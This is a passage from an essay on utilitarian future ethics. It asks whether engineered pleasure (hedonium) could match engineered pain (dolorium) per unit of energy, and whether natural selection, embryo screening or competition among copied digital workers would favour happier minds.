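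Shulman's default guess was that H = D. The worst human pains seem stronger than the best human pleasures, but he attributed this to natural selection, since an animal can lose far more offspring in a moment than it can gain. Someone designing hedonium isn't trying to control an animal's behaviour, so they can make pleasure as intense as possible. If pleasure needs connections to memory or decision-making, pain presumably needs them too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, likewise thought that engineers could make minds whose pleasures were as good as the worst torments are bad.

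According to this argument, evolution explains the imbalance between pleasure and pain, so we have no reason to expect one in minds that didn't evolve. The argument fails if the imbalance also has another cause.

### Are good states harder to make?

Gwern Branwen suggested another cause in the comments. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so he saw no reason to expect as many pleasant states of mind as painful ones. It is easy to cause horrific pain by stimulating nerves in the skin, but hard to cause intense pleasure. He argued that if pleasant states are rare and highly ordered, they should take more energy to create and maintain.

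Shulman replied that pain accompanies disorder in animals because it evolved to signal that the body was failing. Pain also has a direct nerve pathway because damage happens at a particular spot and is easy to detect, while many good things are harder to identify. Someone designing a mind wouldn't have to copy either feature.

A rare arrangement of matter also doesn't necessarily take more resources to produce than a common one. A winning lottery number is rarer than a losing one, but printing it takes no more ink. And dolorium, matter arranged to produce intense pain, would itself be very rare, since most ways of scrambling a brain produce no experience at all.

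Branwen then pointed out that some minds have accurate information about the world and want it to be a certain way. Satisfying such a mind requires changing the world, which could take a lot of energy. This is a serious difficulty for pluralists, who want happiness to come with real friends and real discoveries. For them, the best lives may take far more resources to produce than the worst, because an illusory friendship loses much of its value while an illusory torture chamber is about as bad as a real one. Hedonists don't have this problem, since they are content with blissful minds that know nothing about the world.

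Paul Christiano's *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020) offers a reason why intense pleasure is hard to produce in brains like ours. An animal that finds something harmless too unpleasant will avoid it and usually lose little, but one that finds something useless too pleasant will keep seeking it out. Natural selection would therefore have favoured defences against easy pleasure, such as boredom, with little pressure for defences against easy pain. Christiano doubts that these defences would stop a clever designer, because they only had to stop our ancestors. But anyone who started from a copy of a human brain would have to remove them first, so it is more plausible that intense pleasure and intense pain would take equal resources to produce in minds built from scratch.

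The imbalance might also be part of what valence is. In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi (2026) proposes that valence is the rate at which a self-sustaining system's internal signals change its responsiveness, relative to something like death. Balduzzi measures responsiveness on a logarithmic scale and says this helps explain why bad things affect us more than good ones. On such a scale, a fall from 100 to 50 is a bigger change than a rise from 100 to 150. If the theory is right, redesigning minds might not remove the imbalance. But the theory also implies that a system that doesn't sustain itself feels nothing, so the simplest forms of hedonium and dolorium would both have zero value. Balduzzi has tested the theory only on a minimal model of a body, so for now it should make us only somewhat less confident that H = D.

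### What is a unit of pleasure?

H and D are hard to compare without knowing what they measure. Knutsson (2017) imagines someone asking whether a joule can produce more "fearons", or units of fear, than "pridons", or units of pride. Nobody could answer without first saying what counts as one of each. He thinks Shulman's question also leaves its units undefined, and that it may have no meaningful answer.

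One proposal measures feelings by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in feeling that someone can detect. Suppose a person in agony is 100 such steps below neutral, and an artificial mind can distinguish 1,000 steps between neutral and a mild itch. By this measure, the itch is ten times as bad as the agony. Knutsson suspects that we would regard a machine optimised for such steps as cheating.

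He also observes that H and D measure efficiency, not intensity. The most efficient way to produce a large sum of pleasure might be to make a vast number of mildly contented minds, so H and D could be equal even if the worst possible pain were much more intense than the best possible pleasure. And the formula leaves out the resources needed to invent the two substances, which might be lower for dolorium. This difference would hardly matter to a civilisation that could copy one design across a galaxy, but it could matter to a small group with limited resources.

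Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that pleasure and pain share a common scale, as opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, thinks they are entirely different types of experience. The unpleasantness of pain depends heavily on two brain areas, the anterior cingulate and the insula, while pleasure depends on others, such as the ventral pallidum. Separate brain areas don't settle the matter, because our skin also has separate sensors for warmth and cold, even though both lie on a single temperature scale.

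Even if pleasure and pain lie on a single scale, comparing them requires a neutral point. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses a simple artificial agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for one of 0.3. But the neutral point is arbitrary in an agent this simple, and moving it changes how pleasure and pain compare. The results below assume that every reward takes the same energy to produce.

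| Neutral point | Greatest pleasure | Greatest pain | D/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no pleasure is possible |

Tomasik thinks the neutral point is clearer in complex minds, because we can compare an unfamiliar state with familiar ones, such as enjoying chocolate. He also finds that many components of suffering have a mirror image in happiness. When we suffer, we learn to avoid what we just did and want the experience to stop. When we are happy, we learn to repeat what we just did and want the experience to continue. Hormones and other bodily reactions don't reverse so neatly, but he doubts that they matter much. Although he gives priority to reducing suffering, he accepts that some possible minds could feel pleasures as strong as the strongest pains.

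The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports finding a zero point in language models, along with text and images that push a model's apparent wellbeing far above or below it. It doesn't claim that the models are conscious. Williams (2026) replies in *Do bots feel bad?* that such tests don't adequately distinguish pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgments or role-play. These tests therefore don't yet help us estimate H or D.

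### Might the best pleasure be only the absence of need?

The last row of the table corresponds to the view of Epicurus and his followers, who held that the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding defends a similar view. He suggests that we may be driven mainly by cravings and other needs that bother us, and that what we call pleasure is their satisfaction. If so, no state of mind is better than a perfectly undisturbed one. He cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced many kinds of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good.

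If Vinding is right, H is zero and engineering cannot raise it. However, some experiments Shriver describes are evidence against this view. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system stopped trying to get sugar, but they still made the facial expressions of pleasure when researchers gave it to them. If pleasure were only the satisfaction of a craving, it is hard to see why these rats would have enjoyed the sugar. Vinding could reply that a facial expression is poor evidence of what a rat feels, or that the sugar relieved some other discomfort.

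Someone who is unsure about the view can still do Shulman's calculation. Suppose H is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while D is 1 either way. The expected value of H is then 0.5, and our earlier example gives 50 − 20 = +30, so the future still looks good, though less so than before. A tenfold difference in the resources needed to produce pain would matter much more.

### A moral judgment inside the unit

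Shulman suggested we could measure pleasure and pain partly by looking at what people choose. Suppose people will accept a minute of the worst pain only in return for at least ten minutes of the greatest pleasure. The pain may be ten times as intense, or it may be equally intense and they think avoiding pain matters ten times as much. We can't tell which from the choice alone, so a unit based on choices may already contain a judgment about how much suffering matters.

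Shriver discusses a similar point by the philosopher James Griffin. If it takes three units of pleasure to balance one unit of pain, we can always make the unit of pleasure three times as large. One unit of each then balances by definition, so we have learned nothing about pleasure or pain.

A study that Shriver cites shows why the choice of unit matters. Randy Larsen asked people to record their feelings for 56 days, while other people rated how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days when the good and bad events were about equal, the participants reported more negative feeling than positive. From this and other research, Larsen and a colleague estimated that bad is roughly three times as strong as good. But that estimate compares events, so it leaves open whether a unit of bad feeling is worse than a unit of good feeling is good. Corns (2018) argues in *Rethinking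 the Negativity Bias* that psychologists should give up the general principle that bad is stronger than good.

If we don't separate facts from values, we can count the same aversion to pain twice. In our example, someone who thinks D is ten times H and weighs pleasure and pain equally gets −100, as does someone who thinks H and D are equal but gives pain ten times the weight. Knutsson points out that we couldn't tell these people apart by asking how much hedonium they would accept in exchange for some dolorium. Suppose a third person infers from people's choices that D is ten times H, and then gives pain ten times the weight because suffering seems especially bad. The result is 100 − 2,000 = −1,900, but the choices may already have reflected how bad suffering seems.

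David Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes two ratios of happiness to suffering. The N-ratio is how much happiness someone thinks is needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The E-ratio is how much happiness they expect the future to contain for each unit of suffering. The future has positive expected value if the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio. With 100 expected units of happiness and 20 of suffering, the E-ratio is 5, which is enough for someone whose N-ratio is 1 but not for someone whose N-ratio is 10.

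Tomasik uses a thought experiment to try to isolate the N-ratio. You can press a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss as intense as the torture. A classical utilitarian should press it. Tomasik thinks it obvious that you shouldn't, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2024) found that people tend to give suffering more weight than happiness.

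Shulman would say that these intuitions are skewed, because we know what terrible pain is like but have never felt pleasure of the same intensity. Tomasik responds by scaling both down until we can imagine them, and he suspects many people would still give priority to preventing the suffering. Vinding adds that few of us have come close to the worst suffering either. He also thinks we have a bias in the other direction, because evolution gave us a strong desire to go on existing, which makes us reluctant to conclude that happiness can't make up for suffering.

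We can't settle this by asking the minds involved. Tomasik notes that someone in extreme agony might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, and that someone in extreme bliss might accept endless suffering to make it last a little longer. He sides with the person in agony and acknowledges that this isn't an impartial judgment.

### If pain is cheaper

Some of the hedonist's conclusions hold whether or not H and D are equal. A galaxy of dolorium would be a catastrophe far worse than anything in the history of life on Earth, however much energy pleasure takes to produce. Abolishing suffering, as Pearce proposes, would still be a great improvement. And a joule used to produce hedonium still does some good unless H is zero.

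But if D is much larger than H, a hedonist can no longer assume that it would be good for civilisation to survive and spread. Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first relies on the future being worth having. If the expected future contains 100 joules of hedonium and 20 of dolorium, and D is ten times H, its total value is −100, which is worse than an empty universe. Preventing dolorium would then be more urgent than making hedonium, because cutting the dolorium to 5 joules would raise the total to +50, while doubling the hedonium would raise it only to 0.

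The comparison between H and D hardly matters to people who think some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) shows that some plausible principles about the value of populations together imply this view. Anyone who accepts those principles has to object to any future with suffering that deep, however few resources it takes to produce pleasure. Others can reasonably treat the conclusion as evidence that one of the principles is wrong.

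### How much of either would there be?

Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, accepted that H and D might be equal but doubted that there would be much hedonium or dolorium. If many independent groups colonised space and competed for resources, those that spent their energy on either one would tend to lose ground to those that spent it on reproduction.

Shulman's formula ignores ordinary minds, so it is accurate only if a civilisation devotes enough energy to hedonium and dolorium. Suppose hedonium produces a million times as much pleasure per joule as an ordinary happy mind. If hedonium gets a thousandth of the energy and ordinary happy minds get the rest, it produces about a thousand times as much pleasure as they do. If it gets only a billionth, it produces about a thousandth as much.

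Hedonic Treader also argued that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium should rise and fall together. Rivals can pressure a powerful faction that cares about pleasure and pain by threatening to cause pain, but they gain nothing by making such threats to factions that don't care. Another commenter asked whether promises of intense pleasure might be just as common as threats.

If the amounts are linked, the dolorium that comes with extra hedonium offsets some or all of its benefit. Suppose every 100 joules of hedonium bring 20 joules of dolorium with them. When H and D are equal, each batch adds 80 to the total, so hedonists should want as many batches as possible. When D is ten times H, each batch subtracts 100, so a future with more hedonists is worse by their own standard. They could improve it only by breaking the link, for example by preventing anyone from carrying out such threats.

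## Does selection favour happier minds?

If hedonium and dolorium never get more than a small share of the future's energy, most of its pleasure and pain will belong to ordinary minds that work, compete and reproduce. Possibly nobody will choose how happy those minds are. Their moods would then depend on which feelings had helped earlier minds survive, or had made someone want more minds like them. Natural selection has shaped animals' moods for hundreds of millions of years, so we start with its effects on human moods.

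### Why good fortune wears off

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing options. In its example, a forager looks at the landscape and decides where to search for fruit. Her genes can't specify which tree to climb, because no genome could list every landscape. But they can make her feel good or bad according to how much fruit she brings home, leaving her to choose the tree.

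Her brain has a finite number of neurons, so her happiness has a maximum and a minimum (1 and 0 in the model). She also chooses at random between two options if the happiness she expects from them differs by too little for her to notice. If her happiness were unbounded, it could rise so steeply with fruit that she never confused a good tree with a slightly worse one, and if she could notice every difference, any feeling that rose with fruit would be enough to guide her. Given both limits, her happiness can rise steeply over only a narrow range of harvests, and the best range is the one where she has close decisions to make.

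Suppose the best tree yields 100 fruits on average and the next best 95, and luck varies each harvest with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose she can't notice a difference in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 1,000 fruits, the two trees differ by only 0.005, and she can't tell them apart. Now let her happiness be 1 whenever she gets at least 100 fruits and 0 otherwise. The best tree makes her happy half the time and the other about 31 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.19, which she easily notices. Rayo and Becker prove that an all-or-nothing response like this is the best possible under their assumptions. As she becomes able to notice smaller differences, the best threshold approaches the harvest she should expect if she chooses well.

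If she moves to a richer valley where the two trees yield 200 and 195, a threshold of 100 is useless, because either tree makes her happy every time. Natural selection therefore favours a threshold that moves with her prospects. With a threshold of 200, she can tell the trees apart again, but she is happy only half the time, as before, so doubling her income has not improved her average mood.

The best threshold takes account of anything that helps to predict her harvest. If good fortune tends to last, yesterday's harvest should raise it, which explains habituation, the fading of our pleasure in what we have got used to. If a good season helps everybody, her neighbours' harvests should raise it too, so their success makes her own feel smaller. When both are true, her happiness depends on

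(her harvest now − her harvest last time) − (neighbours' average now − neighbours' average last time)

A neighbour's sudden wealth therefore hurts at first, but she gets used to it even if she stays poorer.

The theory covers only feelings that evolved among hunter-gatherers, and it assumes the two limits on happiness without measuring them. The limits were set at 0 and 1 for convenience, so the forager's worst mood could be agony or just a duller kind of joy, and a hedonist would most want to know which. An appendix considers what would happen if the body worked best at some intermediate level of happiness. The forager's feelings would then vary around that level, which would depend on her body's needs and not on how well her life was going.

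### Do dissatisfied agents do better?

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reach a similar result for artificial learners. They define an agent's happiness at any moment as the reward it has just received, plus the discounted value it now expects from the future, minus the value it expected before:

happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

If an agent expects a reward of 10 every day for ever, and γ is 0.9, it values its future at 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. One day it gets 12 and learns that it will get 12 every day from then on, which is worth 120. Its happiness that day is 12 + 0.9 × 120 − 100 = 20. The next day its happiness is 12 + 0.9 × 120 − 120 = 0, and it stays at 0. In general, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because only surprises affect its happiness, and good and bad surprises cancel out on average.

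This is less gloomy for hedonists because the definition separates happiness from pleasure, which Daswani and Leike equate with the reward itself. The agent that gets 12 a day permanently has more pleasure, even though its happiness returns to zero. The definition also doesn't explain why some people are habitually more cheerful than others. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from 18,420 people who chose between gambles and sure rewards on a smartphone and reported how happy they felt. It predicted the reports no better than each person's total winnings did, with an average correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.59.

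Constant dissatisfaction might still be useful. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents looking for food on a grid of 49 squares, with 1 point for each step spent on the food. The agents learned from a separate reward, which the researchers could adjust:

reward = w₁ × food + w₂ × (food − expectation) + w₃ × (food − aspiration)

The expectation came from the agent's experience, while the aspiration was a fixed standard. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration that led agents to collect the most food.

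In the simplest world, an agent could stay on the food once it found it. Agents that learned only from food scored 1,322 on average over 2,500 steps, while agents that compared everything with an aspiration of 0.9 scored 2,097. Every empty square disappointed the second group, so they came to dislike the squares they had already visited and moved on to new ones. In another world, the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned only from food kept valuing its old location and scored 840 over 5,000 steps, while those that used both expectations and aspirations scored 2,846.

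If we treat the adjusted reward as a rough measure of happiness, as Dubey and colleagues do, the most successful agents were moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were content on empty squares and would probably never find the food. Agents with very high aspirations were miserable and performed badly, because they came to dislike everywhere they went.

This doesn't mean selection must favour unhappy minds. Subtracting a fixed aspiration from every reward lowers them all by the same amount, and it helped here because the agents were still learning. High initial expectations can also encourage exploration, though Dubey and colleagues found that such expectations didn't fully explain the benefits of comparison.

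### What feelings cost

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng asked why animals suffer at all, given that a fall from great enjoyment to slight enjoyment could motivate them just as well. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), he answered that feelings use energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling probably uses more than the last. Suppose an animal succeeds as often as it fails, needs a gap of 10 between how success and failure feel, and uses F² units of resources for a feeling of strength F. If it feels +10 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, it uses 100 units over one success and one failure. If it feels +5 when it succeeds and −5 when it fails, it uses 25 + 25 = 50, so the more efficient design includes suffering.

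This may be the best evolutionary objection to gradients of bliss. On the same assumptions, Pearce's range from +70 to +100 uses 4,900 + 10,000 = 14,900 units of resources, whereas a range from −15 to +15 has the same gap and uses 450. If this is roughly right, natural selection would never have produced Pearce's redesigned people, even if they behaved as sensibly as we do. The extra resources would matter less to a well-fed society that chose to supply them. But nobody has measured what a brain needs to produce a unit of pleasure, and the amount may not rise this steeply or at all.

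Ng also expected suffering to outweigh enjoyment in nature. An eastern oyster releases between half a million and a million eggs at a spawning, and in a stable population nearly all of the offspring must die before breeding. Oysters may feel nothing, but most young trout and bullfrogs also die before breeding, though the ratio is less extreme. In Ng's model, n animals fail for every one that succeeds. Natural selection maximises the difference between the joy of success and the pain of failure, within a fixed budget for one success and n failures. Ng concluded that total suffering always exceeds total enjoyment when n is greater than 1, and called this the Buddhist Premise.

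Twenty-four years later, Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, corrected a mistake in the proof. When failure is common, painful failure uses up more of the available resources, so natural selection makes each failure hurt less. Whether the number of failures outweighs the lower pain of each one depends on how quickly extra resources stop producing extra feeling. Suppose that 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds, and that devoting an amount C of resources to a feeling gives it a strength of C raised to some power.

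| Strength of feeling | One success's enjoyment, compared with one failure's suffering | Total suffering, compared with total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/3) | 10 times as strong | 10 times as much |
| C^(1/2) | 100 times as strong | the same |
| C^(2/3) | 10,000 times as strong | one hundredth as much |

In general, suffering predominates if the square of this function flattens out as spending rises, and enjoyment predominates if it gets steeper. We have no idea which is true of real animals. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, which suggested that creatures with more intense feelings may have a worse balance of enjoyment and suffering. With nine failures per success, for example, a budget of 1 unit per animal gives total enjoyment of 2.3 and suffering of 0.9. Raising the budget to 3 gives enjoyment of 3.0 and suffering of 7.2.

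In a talk about the paper, Groff pointed out that the correction affects only the mathematical argument. Most animals of many species still die soon after birth, and Ng's simpler argument was that such short lives are probably bad. A forum essay, *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, adds that we shouldn't expect common misfortunes to hurt less. Predators eat most baby sea turtles, but the few that escape need their limbs for decades and benefit from learning to protect them. Natural selection therefore gives all the babies a capacity for pain that benefits only the survivors. Hunger can't fade just because it is common, either, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

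The same essay argues that natural selection tolerates chronic misery more readily than chronic bliss. An animal with arthritis may already have bred, and one with parasites may breed anyway, whereas a permanently blissful animal would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. This argument is convincing for wireheads, but less so for animals whose mood is usually high but still responds to events.

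Selection can also spread misery without changing how any event feels. In one of Ng's examples, an animal that survives to breed has a lifetime welfare of +2 and one that dies young has −1. Each adult of one strain has ten offspring, of which three survive, so the strain triples each generation. The total welfare of each brood is 6 − 7 = −1. Each adult of another strain has five offspring, of which two survive, so that strain doubles each generation, and the total for each brood is 4 − 3 = +1. If the strains start out equal in number and nothing limits their growth, the unhappier one will be more than 3,000 times as numerous after 20 generations.

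### Pearce's prediction

Pearce expects the trend to reverse once parents choose their children's genes. In the 2008 talk on BLTC's website, he predicted that suffering of any kind will be biologically impossible within a thousand years, and that this could happen without any grand plan to make the world happier.

The price of reading DNA is falling, and he argues that once a genome costs a few dollars, people everywhere will be able to afford to screen embryos and later to edit them, with software that lets them do it without learning any genetics. He argues that they will use this power to have cheerful children. When he has informally asked people how happy they would want a child's temperament to be on a ten-point scale, most have said 8 or 9, and a surprising number have said 10. Cheerful children are more fun to bring up and more likely to succeed, so even ambitious parents who don't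 care much about happiness have a reason to choose them.

This would raise the average hedonic set point once, but Pearce thinks it will keep rising because each generation's idea of normal will rise with it. He expects a temperament that looks enviable today to seem ordinary to our grandchildren and like an illness to their grandchildren, so parents will go on correcting it. He also argues that every child would benefit if all parents chose happier children, whereas advantages such as height benefit a child only by comparison with others.

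### What parents want, and what they can get

Survey evidence gives more support to the claim that parents would avoid misery than to the claim that they would choose bliss. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, surveyed 1,427 American adults about polygenic screening, which ranks IVF embryos by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Seventy-two per cent approved of selecting embryos based on psychiatric conditions, but 36 per cent approved of selecting based on behavioural traits. A similar share, 37 per cent, supported screening for intelligence.

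If parents treat depression as an illness and cheerfulness as a trait, they may remove the worst temperaments and leave the rest alone. Pearce would reply that the line between illness and trait moves. This is plausible, since doctors now treat many conditions that people once saw as part of someone's character. But his ratchet depends entirely on how far the line moves, which we can't learn from today's surveys.

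These opinions may also be shallow. In a separate experiment with 192 people, Furrer and colleagues asked half to consider a list of possible problems first, and those people approved less and were more often unsure. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* likewise warns that high approval may reflect a first reaction to the idea. It describes a survey of 6,823 Americans who imagined they were already having IVF and that screening for educational attainment was free and safe. Even then, only 38 per cent thought they were more likely than not to use it.

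Going through IVF just to choose an embryo is a bigger step. In the study by Furrer and colleagues, 30 per cent said they would probably or definitely consider it, and 45 per cent said they probably or definitely wouldn't. About 2.6 per cent of American babies are now born through IVF, nearly all to people who used it for some other reason.

The embryo-screening industry is moving towards selection for traits other than disease. Furrer and colleagues reported that firms were screening only for physical and psychiatric conditions, although one had previously offered some other traits. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* mentions reports that Heliospect, an American start-up, was preparing to let parents select for IQ and height. In June 2025 another American firm, Nucleus Genomics, began selling a $5,999 service that compares embryos on intelligence, height and disease risk. Firms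 have promoted health and intelligence far more than cheerfulness.

They would also have little to sell to parents who wanted a cheerful child. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2016) studied nearly 300,000 people and built a genetic score that explained about 0.9 per cent of the variation in well-being. Embryos from the same parents share much of their DNA, so only about half of the variation in a score is available to choose from. If a couple picks the best of n embryos, the expected gain is roughly

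k × √(R²/2) standard deviations

where R² is the share of variation that the score explains and k is how far the best of n random draws typically lies above the average. For five embryos, k is 1.16, so the gain is 1.16 × √(0.009/2), or about 0.08 of a standard deviation. On a ten-point happiness scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a fifth of a point.

Scores for depression do better. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium published a study of about five million people. Its score explained up to 5.8 per cent of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry. By the same formula, choosing the best of five embryos would lower a child's liability by 0.2 standard deviations, which would reduce a 15 per cent chance of depression to about 11 per cent. The true benefit is probably smaller, because scores often predict differences between siblings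 less well than differences between strangers. They also work less well for people of other ancestries.

At 0.08 standard deviations per generation, raising average well-being by one standard deviation would take more than three centuries, even if every parent in the world took part. But Pearce is predicting a thousand years ahead, and the scores will improve. A score that explained 30 per cent of the variation, somewhat less than twin studies attribute to genes, would raise the average by 0.45 standard deviations per generation, so the same rise would take a little over two generations. The main obstacle would then be participation. If only 2.6 per cent of children were chosen this way, the same score would raise the average by about 0.01 standard deviations per generation, which unscreened births could easily cancel out.

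### Who has the most children?

Modern selection doesn't seem to favour cheerfulness among people who don't choose their children's genes. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui (2022) compared 33 genetic scores of about 400,000 British people in UK Biobank, a large medical database, with how many children they had. People with scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health tended to have fewer children, while those with a higher genetic risk of depression tended to have slightly more.

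They attribute the pattern mainly to earnings rather than mood. People with better earning prospects give up more income when they take time off to raise children, so they tend to start later and have fewer. The pattern was strongest among poorer people and younger parents, and it reversed among people who had their first child late. A change in wages or childcare could therefore weaken the pattern. The effects are also small, and UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than the average Briton.

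Depression itself, as opposed to a genetic risk of it, seems to have little effect on how many children people have, which doesn't suggest that natural selection will soon make low mood less common. Robert Power and colleagues (2013) used Swedish records on 2.3 million people and found that men who had been treated for depression had slightly fewer children than their unaffected siblings, while women who had been treated had about as many. The brothers and sisters of depressed people had slightly more children than average.

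Pearce admits that unplanned births are a powerful objection to his prediction. Teenagers will keep getting pregnant by accident, and billions of people may reject embryo screening for religious reasons or out of habit. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues (2020) estimated that 48 per cent of the world's pregnancies were unintended, although about three in five of these ended in abortion.

Pearce replies that medicine will eventually stop people ageing and that almost everyone will accept the treatment. With hardly anyone dying, the Earth will in his view fill up, whether its limit is 15 billion people or 150 billion, and societies will have to control births tightly and keep them rare. Each birth will then be a momentous event, and he thinks it unlikely that very happy and intelligent people would choose to create somebody capable of misery. He assumes that people will stay biological and that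 few will leave for other stars for centuries at least, since giving up biological bodies or emigrating could relieve the population pressure.

Pearce acknowledges that an inclination to cheat would spread quickly if most people obeyed the limit. Suppose one person in a thousand ignores it, and their descendants inherit the inclination and triple in number each generation while the rest of the population stays the same size. After seven generations, the cheats would outnumber everyone else by about two to one. The controls would therefore have to be close to perfect, and Pearce expects them to be intrusive.

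His reply also shifts the argument from billions of parents who each want a happy child to an authority that decides who is born. Pearce may be right that the authority would want people to be happy. But it might care more about obedience or hard work, and the set point would then rise only if happy people were also obedient or hard-working.

### Do happy people work harder?

There is some evidence that happier people work harder. In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi paid volunteers to add up sets of two-digit numbers against the clock, after cheering up a random selection of them with a comedy clip in some experiments and with chocolate, fruit and drinks in another. These people got about 12 per cent more sums right than the rest, mostly because they attempted more. In a further study, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or a serious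 illness in the family were less happy and less productive.

In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023), Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward asked about 1,800 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres to report their happiness every week for six months. Good sales could also make workers happy, so the researchers used the weather to separate cause from effect. Gloomy weather outside a call centre lowered the workers' mood, but it shouldn't have affected demand, because their customers lived all over the country. The researchers estimated that happy workers were about 13 per cent more productive. These workers turned more of their calls into sales but didn't work longer hours.

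Cheerfulness may help more in selling than in other work, since customers can hear it. Both studies also measure changes in mood, not its usual level. If Rayo and Becker are right, people respond to doing better than they expected, and someone who watched comedy before work every day would soon expect it. The 12 per cent gain might then disappear. The studies therefore show that employers benefit from cheering people up, but not that a workforce with a higher set point would permanently produce more.

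### The mood of copied workers

Employers could select for mood far more effectively if they could copy workers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future in which people can scan a human brain and run it as software, called an em (short for emulation). Employers would make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people, and competition between the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Ems would work most of their waking hours, but they would live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease, and employers would mostly copy people who like to work hard. Hanson thinks such workers would probably be reasonably content.

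Employers could also choose when to copy a worker. They would do it the morning after a holiday rather than at the end of an exhausting week, because a rested copy would work better. Suppose that one rested em makes 1,000 copies of itself every morning. Each copy works for ten hours and then ends, while the original spends those ten hours at leisure. The original would remember only leisure, although 99.9 per cent of the hours that it and its copies live through are work. Asking ems how their lives had gone would therefore tell us very little about how most of them felt.

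Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* whether maximally efficient work would be fun. He warns against answering by imagining how we would feel in a brain emulation's place, because its owners could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners who wanted only profit would choose the most productive mood, so whether the work was fun would depend on which mood that was.

Most people today say they are fairly happy, with an average of about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in the surveys Bostrom cites. This might be because moderate happiness is useful to minds like ours, though Bostrom points out that it may have been useful for reasons that wouldn't apply to ems. Perhaps cheerfulness evolved to show other people that we were healthy and popular, and an employer who can inspect a worker's code doesn't need that display. Cheerful workers might also daydream more, and an anxious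 determination to avoid mistakes might suit most jobs better. Bostrom claims only that we can't rule these possibilities out.

The answer matters much more if minds can be copied. If anxious accountants were 1 per cent more accurate, an employer today would hardly notice, because other differences between accountants are much larger. But if employers could make a million identical accountants and choose their mood, they might make nearly all of them anxious to gain that 1 per cent. Cheerful minds could spread just as quickly if they had the advantage. The most productive mood would probably differ between jobs, so a copied workforce might include joyful salespeople and frightened safety inspectors.

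### Usefulness and preference

In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue that natural selection shaped every human emotion solely to change behaviour in ways that increase our reproductive success relative to other people's. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether consciousness evolved for a purpose. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, the philosopher Walter Veit responds to a critic, Daichi Suzuki, who doubts that consciousness is an adaptation. Veit defends the view that valence evolved as a common currency for weighing different needs. If Suzuki is right, feelings are a by-product of something in the brain that evolution selected for, and we have even less reason to expect them to be pleasant.

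Selection favours happier minds only if their happiness helps them do something that spreads minds like theirs, such as find food, raise children or sell products. Suppose one mind's happiness ranges from +70 to +100 and another's from −10 to +10, but both act the same way and need the same resources to run. Selection would favour neither, so parents, employers or governments who cared even slightly about happiness could choose the happier mind without putting it at a competitive disadvantage.

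The difficult case is where a happier mind would be less efficient, either because pleasure uses more energy, as Ng's model implies, or because a little fear prevents mistakes. Many parents would gladly accept a child who earned 1 per cent less and enjoyed life far more, but an employer who made the same choice for a million copied workers would have higher costs than a rival who didn't.

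## Would competition wear hedonic values away?

An employer who paid slightly more to keep a million workers happy might absorb the cost for years. But over many generations, rivals who didn't pay it could grow faster and end up owning nearly everything. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether competition could remove everything we value in this way while wealth, technology and intelligence kept increasing. He wants to undermine the comforting view that evolution has produced better and better forms of life so far and will therefore keep doing so. He doesn't predict that competition will remove everything we value.

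Past progress is weaker evidence that progress will continue than it looks. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins, before intelligent beings evolve. Those who evolved on the remaining planets would all look back on a long record of progress, as we do. And even if progress up to now was almost inevitable, the conditions that produced it could change.

### Outsourced minds and endless work

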